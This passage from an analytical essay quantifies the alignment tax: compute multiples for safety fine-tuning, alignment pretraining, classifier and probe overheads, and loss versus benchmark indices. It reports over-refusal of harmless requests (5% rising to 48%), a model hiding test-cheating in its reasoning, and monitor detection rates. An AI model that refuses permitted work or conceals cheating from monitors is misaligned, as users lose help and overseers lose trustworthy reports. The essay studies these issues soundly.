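The figure for DirectRefusal on MATH500 is barely usable. The altered model scored far below the 7-billion-parameter model, so both curves extrapolate a long way and their estimates differ by a factor of ten. The scores show only that the slowdown is greater than 4.6, the ratio between the two model sizes.

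STAR-1 is a rare case where published scores also give a recovery multiple, because Sun, Liu and colleagues applied it to a larger model too. With STAR-1, the average score is 61.5% at 7 billion parameters and 68.7% at 14 billion. Without STAR-1, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.5%. By interpolation, a model with STAR-1 would need about 10 billion parameters to match that score. The recovery multiple is therefore about 1.5, close to the slowdown of 1.4.

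### One model, several multiples

The three rows for Qwen2.5-7B describe a single fine-tuned model, but the implied slowdown ranges from 1.1 to 13. Interpolating between the smaller models, we would expect its SimpleQA score from a model with about 0.7 billion parameters. A model of that size would score in the low forties on MMLU, but the fine-tuned model scored 72%. No model on the pretraining curve has this combination of scores. Fine-tuning changed some behaviours a great deal and left most of the model's knowledge intact, while training with less compute would have made the model worse at nearly everything. Each multiple in the table therefore applies to one test and does not measure the effective compute of the whole model.

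Models in one family can also differ in more than compute. DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter model from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics and its 14-billion-parameter model from the general version, which probably explains much of the 19-point jump in MMLU scores between them. STAR-1 lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 1.75 points. That loss is equivalent to a slowdown of only 1.06 on the steep slope between the two DeepSeek models, but 1.2 on the shallower slope between Qwen2.5's 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. The recovery multiple for STAR-1 may also be too low, because it relies on the same pair of DeepSeek models.

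Test settings can matter more than either problem. Xie and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2% on MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.8% on MATH for the same model. The choice of problems is very unlikely to explain a 56-point gap. More likely causes are the prompt, the length limit and how the software extracted the final answer. If safety training changes how a model presents its answers, a test with strict settings could record a large loss even though the model solves as many problems as before.

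A model may also score lower because it declines to answer, and most capability tests contain too few sensitive questions to show how often it does so. Sun, Liu and colleagues measured refusals separately, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The untreated 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% of them. SAVeR² raised this to 48%, and adding harmless examples to the training brought it down to 22%. The safety scores indicate that the slowdown of 1.06 applies to the version that refused 48%. A user whose legitimate question is refused gets no help, and extra pretraining would not make the model more willing to answer.

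### Repairing a loss without more pretraining

DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips and lowered the GPQA score of s1.1-32B to 35.4%, below the 40.4% that the original Qwen model scored before it was trained to reason at length. A plausible explanation is that the model copied the short, fixed line of thought in the safety examples and stopped working through problems. If so, it lost a habit rather than knowledge, and using eight times more pretraining compute would be a very inefficient way to restore that habit.

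Xie and colleagues tested a remedy that needs far fewer resources. They suspected that safety examples written by people or other models pull a model away from its own way of reasoning, so they had s1.1-7B rewrite each example in its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Fine-tuning on the original DirectRefusal examples had lowered the average score on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. The rewritten examples lowered it only to 48.7%, preventing about three-quarters of the loss. The safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the original examples. They also found that as few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, which suggests that much of the damage came from unnecessary training.

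Other methods alter the training updates. Each update follows a gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters most improves the training objective. Sun, Zhang and colleagues estimate which directions matter for general ability, using 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and remove them from the safety gradient:

*g*new = *g* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*g*)

Here *g* is the safety gradient and the columns of *U* are the protected directions. To a first approximation, the remaining update leaves performance on the 400 examples unchanged. The approximation becomes less accurate as the parameters change, so the method recalculates *U* during training.

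On Qwen2.5-7B, about an hour of extra fine-tuning on a few hundred examples raised the SimpleQA score after safety training from 0.8% to 3.6%, slightly above the untreated model's 3.3%. This eliminated the apparent slowdown, which had been a factor of 3 to 13. So few examples could hardly have added the missing facts, so the model must still have contained them. On IFEval, the score rose from 57.3% to 63.0%, which reduces the slowdown from a factor of 1.5–1.9 to about 1.1.

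Niu and colleagues instead preserve the model's internal signals. They run 1,000 general examples through the model, record the inputs *K* to each weight matrix, and restrict the change in the weights, Δ, so that Δ*K* is approximately zero and each matrix gives nearly the same output as before on those inputs. This made each training step 5–8% slower. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, conventional training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers lowered the MMLU score from 63.8% to 57.8% and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.4% to 62.6%. With the restricted updates, the scores were 63.6% and 76.4%, but the score on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, still fell by three points.

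These comparisons are fair only if the repaired model is as safe as the damaged one. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the protected model scored 87% on a test of refusing harmful requests, compared with 90% after ordinary safety training. Mixing in 10,000 general examples lowered the score to 70%, so any capability it preserved came partly from weaker safety training. The problem is clearer with Niu and colleagues' conventional method, which had a small tax because the training achieved almost nothing. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores by less than half a point on MMLU and one point on GSM8K, but attacks on the model succeeded more often on one safety test and about as often on most others.

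A developer needs no more compute to make up for a benchmark loss than the smallest effective repair uses. If an hour of fine-tuning restores the score at the same level of safety, the developer needs only that hour, even if the loss implies a tenfold slowdown. A compute multiple is more informative for the loss that remains after the developer has tried repairs that take little compute. For s1.1-7B, that would be the nine points that Xie and colleagues did not recover.

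### Negative taxes need the right baseline

Several safety methods have raised capability scores. In Niu and colleagues' comparison, BFPO, which trains on both general and safety data, raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 75.4% to 78.3%. SAVeR² raised the 14-billion-parameter model's five-test average from 73.4% to 73.8%, a slowdown of about 0.96. Taken at face value, the safer model performs like the original trained with about 4% more compute.

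SAVeR² trains on safety at the same time as on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. When the safety gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient, the method removes the conflicting part. The right baseline for measuring the tax would be a model trained on the reasoning problems alone, which might gain more than SAVeR² does. Sun, Liu and colleagues use this comparison when they derive the method, defining the tax of each update relative to an update on reasoning alone. But their results table compares SAVeR² with models that had no extra reasoning training.

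According to the paper, the method "effectively" eliminates the safety tax, but the proof covers only the reasoning objective used in training and leaves a remainder that grows with the size of the updates. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, which implies a slowdown of 1.3 to 1.4. The MMLU score of DeepSeek's R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. No smaller model with the same recipe is available to estimate a slope, but with the exponent of 0.5 assumed in earlier examples, that loss would correspond to a slowdown of about 1.3.

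### Alignment pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* tested a much earlier intervention. It pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and in some runs it mixed in about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the standard model chose the misaligned action in 34% of test scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on the documents throughout pretraining.

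The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%. When the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of training or in a short extra stage at the end, it fell to 47%. They trained no smaller models, so their results don't show how these scores change with compute. Even with the same assumed exponent of 0.5 for every test, the multiples for the model that averaged 45% vary widely. Its IFEval score did not change, which gives a slowdown of 1. MMLU fell from 53% to 51%, a slowdown of 1.3. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, fell from 66% to 55%. That gives a slowdown of 18, because 55% is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

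Adding the documents in the short final stage reduced the loss on PIQA to three points but increased it on MMLU to six. The researchers suggest that their original pretraining data was unusually well tuned to several of these tests, so adding almost any other text might lower the scores. They changed the order of the data in the first version, and had the budget for only one run of each version. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tests a related intervention between pretraining and fine-tuning, found that scores on most of eight capability tests stayed within a narrow band.

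The benefit may be less durable than these scores suggest. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for assigning trading ships. After fine-tuning on examples where following the charter was also the most profitable choice, the model followed the charter 90% of the time when the charter and profit conflicted. When 2% of those examples favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In that case, a developer would have incurred the full alignment tax for very little lasting alignment.

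## Costs paid each time the model runs

A developer pays for alignment training once, but some safety measures use extra compute every time the model answers. The model might write several answers and return only the best one, or reason at greater length in text that people can follow. A second model might screen requests and replies. This extra inference compute is an alignment tax even if benchmark scores stay the same.

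### Leike's percentage

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Leike, defines a performance tax of *T*% as needing *T*% more inference compute for an aligned model to regain the baseline's score. This is a recovery multiple of 1 + *T*/100, measured in inference compute instead of training compute. For example, an aligned model has a 100% tax if it matches the baseline only by writing two answers to every question and keeping the better one, which is called best-of-2.

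In Leike's second example, the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and Leike overstates the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%. The model would have written one of those four answers anyway, so it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original compute, which is a 30% tax. The developer also has to know which tasks need the extra answers, since using best-of-4 on every task would raise the tax to 300%.

These figures exclude the compute used to choose the best answer. If a scoring model as large as the original reads every candidate, best-of-2 takes about four times the compute of a single answer, and the tax is 300% instead of 100%. For the same reason, the verifier described earlier, which picked the best of 100 answers, multiplied inference compute by 200.

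Finding *T* for a real model requires a curve of score against inference compute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such curves for up to 12 recent models on seven benchmarks. They allowed far more tokens than usual and let the models submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. If the score rises evenly with the logarithm of tokens, regaining two lost points would take about 48% more tokens, though this estimate is based on only twelve problems.

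Recovering the same two points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, would take 76% more tokens if the model learns whether each submission is correct, and 187% more if it doesn't. Even the second figure is optimistic, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was right. On HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, about 600 times more tokens added only 0.3 points, so no realistic amount of extra inference of this kind would recover a two-point loss.

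### Screening requests and replies

The best-documented overheads come from classifiers that block jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful help. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that runs one classifier on the user's input and another on the model's output. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the system cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. It increased compute by 23.7%, so *T* is 23.7. Finding *T* doesn't require a score curve here because the classifiers leave the model itself unchanged. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

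According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor, these costs limited how practical the first system was to deploy. Anthropic first tried a classifier that reads each reply together with the request. As Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, this more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers but used 50% more compute, apparently compared with the first system. Anthropic then put a cheaper screen in front of it. The screen is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that Claude computes anyway, and only the exchanges it flags go on to the expensive stage. The overhead of such a cascade is

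overhead = *c*₁ + *p* · *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the screen, *c*₂ is the cost of the expensive stage, and *p* is the share of traffic that the screen flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the finished system costs a fortieth as much as the classifier that read every exchange in full. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, which fits the other figures, since 23.7% × 1.5 / 40 is about 0.9%. When Anthropic ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, it turned away about one harmless request in 2,000.

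Google DeepMind uses a similar design. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a probe scores each exchange and passes those that score between two thresholds to a larger language model, so the developer can adjust the cost by moving the thresholds. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, the probe passes on about 8% of traffic, and the cascade costs roughly a fiftieth as much as using the larger model alone. If both figures describe the same setting, the exchanges passed on must be much shorter than average, because running the larger model on 8% of ordinary traffic would cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all traffic. *Exstill* also reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment at "significant compute cost", but gives no percentage.

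The same safeguard may add a larger percentage overhead to one model than to another. A separate classifier that adds 1% to the compute needed to run a large model would add about 5% for a model that needs a fifth as much compute.

### Reasoning that people can follow

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before answering, which people and other models can check for misbehaviour. Every token uses compute, so developers want to shorten this text, but a shorter version may omit what a monitor needs.

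Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured this tradeoff with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. They trained it to reason more briefly. Another language model then rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the reasoning behind the answer and whether an unaided person could understand it. On GPQA Diamond, the combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

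They then trained the shortened model to make its reasoning more informative. The training rewarded a chain of thought if it made the model's answer more predictable than other chains for the same question did. This recovered 56% of the lost rating while keeping 80% of the token savings. On AIME mathematics problems, it recovered 24% and kept 73%.

The value of *T* depends on how much the first stage shortened the reasoning. If it cut 1,000 tokens to 500, adding back a fifth of the saving brings the total to 600, which is a tax of 20% relative to the shortened model. If it cut 1,000 tokens to 250, adding back a fifth of the saving brings the total to 400, a tax of 60%. In both cases the model still uses fewer tokens than it did originally.

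Longer text does not by itself make reasoning easier to monitor. In a second experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a smaller model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and conceal it in its reasoning. After their training, a monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheating. After training that rewarded only length, the reasoning averaged almost exactly the same number of tokens, but the monitor caught only 4%.

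### Converting inference compute into training compute

To compare these overheads with the training multiples in earlier sections, we need a trade-off curve. It joins the combinations of training compute and inference compute that produce the same score. Suppose that ten times more training compute lets a model reach a given score with *f* times less inference compute. If the same exchange rate holds all along the curve, a safety measure that multiplies inference compute by *m* is equivalent to multiplying training compute by

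*r* = *m*^(1/log₁₀ *f*)

With *r* times more training compute, the model could reach its old score using 1/*m* as much inference compute. The safety measure would then raise inference compute back to its original level.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured an early curve of this kind. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations. On a 9-by-9 board, programs with ten times more training compute needed about 15 times less search to play equally well, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training. Jones suggests that the two can substitute for each other this way because a search has to find a good move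 in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

Villalobos and Atkinson reviewed several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute in 2023, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* tabulates their results. Their rule of thumb was that each technique cuts one kind of compute about tenfold but increases the other by somewhat more than tenfold. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* summarizes this early work as showing that ten times more inference compute is often worth 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute.

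MIRI's August 2026 analysis gives a curve for modern language models. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. The analysis describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its figures give a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

By this curve, the developer would need about 38% more training compute to offset the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers, which would add $38 million to a $100 million run. The factor of 14.4 counts tokens, and a larger model uses more compute for each token. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, a model trained with ten times the compute is 3.2 times as large. Its saving in inference compute is then 14.4/3.2, so *f* is about 4.5, and the formula gives *r* = 1.237^(1/0.66), or about 1.38. Treating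 tokens as compute would have given 20% instead of 38%. The successor's 1% overhead converts to about 1.5% more training compute.

The true multiple may be higher than 1.38. The analysis compares the best models in each band of training compute, and those with more training may also be newer and better designed. If so, part of their saving in tokens comes from better methods, and training compute alone saves less than the comparison suggests.

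The following table applies the same conversion to the earlier curves. Each row assumes that the exchange rate is constant over the range shown.

| How inference compute varies | Source | Increase in training compute | Inference compute it replaces | Training multiple equivalent to a 23.7% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search in Hex | Jones | 10× | 15× | 1.20 |
| Tree search in games | Epoch AI | 40× | 40× | 1.24 |
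| Removing unneeded parameters | Epoch AI | 10× | 10× | 1.24 |
| Training a smaller model for longer | Epoch AI | 16× | 5× | 1.44 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | Epoch AI | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 1.11 |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | Epoch AI | 10× | 28× | 1.16 |
| Longer reasoning on GPQA Diamond | MIRI | 10× | 4.5× | 1.38 |

The same overhead is therefore equivalent to 11% to 44% more training compute. The right row depends on how the developer would use a better model to save inference compute. A company that runs a chatbot might use a smaller model, while one that searches for mathematical proofs might draw fewer samples.

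The exchange rate also varies by task. The MIRI analysis compares two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times more compute than the other. The larger model gained about five times as much per additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. The tradeoff also works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, according to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*.

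Newer models do not always use less inference compute for the same work. McFadyen and colleagues found that successive generations improved mainly by solving more tasks, and more reliably. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, they found no significant reduction in the tokens needed for tasks a model could already solve.

### When nobody can check the answers

Repeated sampling takes little compute when a program can recognise a correct answer. Suppose alignment training lowers a model's success rate from 70% to 68% on tasks with a perfect checker. If second attempts succeed as often as first attempts, the model can regain the two points by retrying about 3% of tasks (0.02/0.68), so *T* is about 3. If the failures are mostly on problems the model almost never solves, *T* will be much larger.

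Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add repeated sampling to the Chinchilla scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *G*/*k*^*γ*

Here *k* is the number of samples, *L* falls as the model becomes more likely to get at least one of them right, and *G* and *γ* determine how much sampling helps. The last term shrinks towards zero as *k* grows. If an intervention raises the rest of the formula by more than the current value of that term, no number of samples can bring *L* back down to its original value.

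Roberts and colleagues studied 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters and found that a developer who plans to sample repeatedly should train a smaller model on more text. They compared two models with equal training and inference compute on the word-prediction test Lambada. The best conventional model had 455 million parameters, could draw about two samples per question and scored 27%. A model with 37 million parameters could draw 27 samples and scored 50%. A tax measured against a baseline designed for single answers may therefore not apply to a product that relies on repeated sampling.

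These scores count a question as solved if any sample is right, but a correct sample helps a user only if something can pick it out. METR quotes an earlier finding that, without automatic checking, majority voting and reward models stop improving beyond several hundred samples. In the mathematical model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra inference compute is more useful than extra training only when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough.

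A checker that makes mistakes also limits the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. If the model generates answers until the checker accepts one, the accepted answer will be correct 0.40/(0.40 + 0.06), or 87%, of the time, and allowing more attempts cannot raise that figure.

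### One payment or many

Extra training compute is a fixed cost, while the cost of an inference overhead grows with use. In the worked conversion, the developer could offset the first classifiers by spending another $38 million on training. If the model's lifetime inference bill is $100 million, paying the 23.7% overhead costs less, at about $24 million. If the bill is $1 billion, the overhead costs $237 million, and more training is the better choice as long as the trade-off curve still holds. The two options cost the same at an inference bill of about $160 million.

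Epoch AI derives a rule for dividing compute between training and inference. If *β* orders of magnitude of training compute can replace *α* orders of magnitude of inference compute, total compute is lowest when the developer uses a share *α*/(*α* + *β*) for training. If the exchange is one for one, that share is half. A developer who uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then use 10 for each and get the same performance with about a fifth of the total. The rule assumes that developers can predict demand, which Epoch AI acknowledges they can't do perfectly. Demand is also uncertain when a developer converts an inference overhead into dollars, so the developer has to state how much use it expects.

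Neither kind of compute measures delay. Generating sixteen answers in parallel on separate chips takes about as long as generating one, while a chain of thought sixteen times longer takes roughly sixteen times as long. Leike's measure gives a tax of 1,500% in both cases. Delays before release are even harder to express in compute. Leike points out that each day spent on alignment costs the developer revenue if customers would have paid for the unaligned model. Developers spend much of that time collecting human judgements and debugging the training process, and a larger training run would not shorten either.

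## What released models show about loss and benchmark indices as yardsticks

The multiples for data filtering and interpretable models come mostly from loss, while those for safety training come from benchmark scores. The choice of measure matters because the two don't always improve together. OpenAI and Anthropic published pretraining losses for their models in late 2026, and comparing these with benchmark results shows how far the two measures can diverge.

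### OpenAI's loss figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 base models (pretrained models without any post-training). In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains that loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 0.91 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

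OpenAI tested every model on the same held-out text from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

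Pachocki argues that most AI techniques use abilities that models gain by learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is central to progress in AI. He wants developers to compare their losses and adopt common limits that no developer would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The proposal concerns the pace of AI development, but like a loss-based alignment tax, it assumes that loss is a good proxy for capability.

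OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka would have liked to see loss plotted against training FLOP as well. Without the FLOP figures, nobody can use the chart to find a compute multiple, since a newer model's lower loss may come from more compute, better methods, or both.

The measure has other limits. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so the measure misses any gains from it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI also admits the held-out set is small, and mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss per token about 5% higher, so GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.96. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be a substantial improvement,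 although on the chart it looks like almost none.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of four to ten times.

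The same increase in loss looks much less serious at the new, faster rate of progress. An intervention that raises loss by 0.01 cancels about five and a half months of progress at the old rate, but only about three weeks at the new one.

One possible explanation for the break is that OpenAI was catching up, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw considers this the default explanation and criticises METR's analysis for omitting it. If this is right, the rate of 0.156 a year is temporary and a poor basis for long-term conversions.

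The break could also be partly an artefact of the test, because all of the held-out text is code and recent models may have trained on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested a related worry on open-weight models. The base models' losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to the main result. This makes the explanation less likely, but Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models.

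Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in 2026 in Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, 2026, though the change is less distinct than in OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This fits the idea that OpenAI's loss fell faster partly because OpenAI was catching up, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster.

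### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The main alternative to loss is an index that combines many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can compare two models even if they have never taken the same test. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025), whose first author also led the 2024 study of algorithmic progress in language models. It predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

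score = *σ*(*α*_*b*(*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*C*_*m* is the model's capability and *D*_*b* is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, *α*_*b*, determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the available scores. It puts models with scores on different benchmarks on the same scale, as long as other models have scores on both.

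The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. For example, shifting every capability and difficulty by the same amount changes none of the predictions. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

This method accounts for the way benchmark scores flatten near their limits. Suppose a model has a capability of 150 and is tested on two benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1. It scores 50% on the one with a difficulty of 150 and 95% on the one with a difficulty of 120. If an intervention lowers its capability to 148, the same two-point loss on the index reduces the first score by five percentage points and the second by only one.

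The distances on such a scale are less reliable than the ranking. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a similar model of benchmark scores to track the price of AI services at constant quality. When Zhu excluded benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But the estimated rate of price change moved by 0.49 log points a year, which is large compared with the main estimate of a 0.73-point annual fall. It is therefore safer to measure an alignment tax by finding a baseline that performs equally well than by counting the index points lost.

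### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan compares pretraining loss with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from the article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |
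| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss fell by only 0.002, but the index rose by 22 points. The gain came largely from reinforcement learning, which trained the later models to reason. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but a lower index score than o1 or o3, so the two measures rank the models' capabilities differently.

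The losses of Claude models cannot be compared directly with those of OpenAI models, because each company measures loss on its own code. Only the slopes of the loss curves are comparable.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he names three drawbacks of using it as a limit on development. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, and a developer can change the number by rearranging training or altering the test's format. A limit on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic plans to track several measures instead, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI accelerates AI research.

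Ivanov estimated how much progress does not show up in loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The models had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model, corrected for differences between tokenizers. At the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so improvement at constant loss was about half as fast. Ivanov does not know whether the result also holds for closed models such as GPT and Claude.

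The opposite puzzle appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss suddenly fell faster but the ECI and METR's own capability index showed no matching change in trend. On December 5, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in the loss of their base model and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from better use of tokens in one period and from lower loss in the next, an index that reflects both could rise steadily. The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

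An index built from WeirdML V2, the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration after reasoning models arrived, fits this explanation. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, so the model has less opportunity to benefit from extra output. However, the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change in pace.

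### Taxes that loss misses or exaggerates

Post-training interventions don't change the base model's loss, so a large tax may not show up in it. Fine-tuning s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal implied a compute slowdown factor of 6.6 to 8.0 on GPQA Diamond, but the base model's loss would imply a factor of exactly 1, or no tax.

Measuring loss again after the intervention would not solve the problem. Post-training teaches a model to answer in a particular way instead of continuing any text it is given, so its loss on ordinary text can rise even as it gets better at the tasks people want done. In that case, a researcher who compared losses would record an alignment tax that did not exist.

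Loss can exaggerate a tax for another reason. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. Alignment work could produce a milder version of this. Suppose an intervention makes a model avoid certain words that make up one token in a thousand, lowering the probability it gives each of them from one in ten to one in a million. That adds about 0.0115 to its average loss, equivalent to six months of OpenAI's progress at the rate before 2026, even though the model might lose no useful ability.

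Loss is still a sensible yardstick for an intervention in pretraining, such as a data filter. It changes smoothly and has no ceiling that distorts small differences, and researchers can measure it in models too small to do well on benchmarks. But two base models with equal loss may not benefit equally from post-training. If a filter removed many worked solutions to hard problems, average loss might hardly change, but reinforcement learning would have less to build on. A developer who wants to know the tax on the finished product has to give both base models the same post-training and compare their benchmark scores.

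### Turning a multiple into a delay

A compute multiple can also be stated as a delay, because better methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. To estimate how fast this happens, researchers compare the capabilities of models released at different times with the compute used to train them. A simple version of the calculation assumes that

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *gt* + constant

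Here *C* is capability on the index, *F* is training compute and *t* is time in years. The constant *k* is how much *C* rises per unit of ln *F*, and *g* is how much it rises per year from better methods. To reach the same *C* a year later, ln *F* must be lower by *g*/*k*, so the compute required falls by a factor of e^(*g*/*k*) each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts this factor at about six.

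If an intervention has a recovery multiple *r*, progress at that rate makes up for it in

12 × ln *r* / ln 6 months

A multiple of 1.4 therefore means a delay of about two months, and a multiple of 10 means about fifteen. The penalty of 100 to 1,000 for weight-sparse transformers would mean a delay of roughly two and a half to four years. The compute slowdown gives a slightly different delay. With a slowdown of 1.4, the altered model performs like a baseline that the developer could have trained with the same compute two months earlier.

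The delay depends on the rate of progress, as the next table shows. The middle column uses the rate from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. The last column assumes the developer also triples its training compute every year, so effective compute grows 18-fold.

| Recovery multiple | Methods improve 6-fold a year | Methods improve 2.8-fold a year | Methods improve 6-fold and compute triples |
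|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 months | 2.1 months | 0.8 months |
| 1.4 | 2.3 months | 3.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 2 | 4.6 months | 8.0 months | 2.9 months |
| 10 | 15.4 months | 26.6 months | 9.6 months |

The 2024 study measured performance by how well models predict text, whereas the sixfold rate comes from benchmarks. This probably explains part of the difference between the two rates, since benchmark scores also reflect better post-training. Each multiple should be paired with the rate measured the same way, the slower one for loss and the sixfold one for benchmarks. Applying the sixfold rate to a loss-based multiple could understate the delay.

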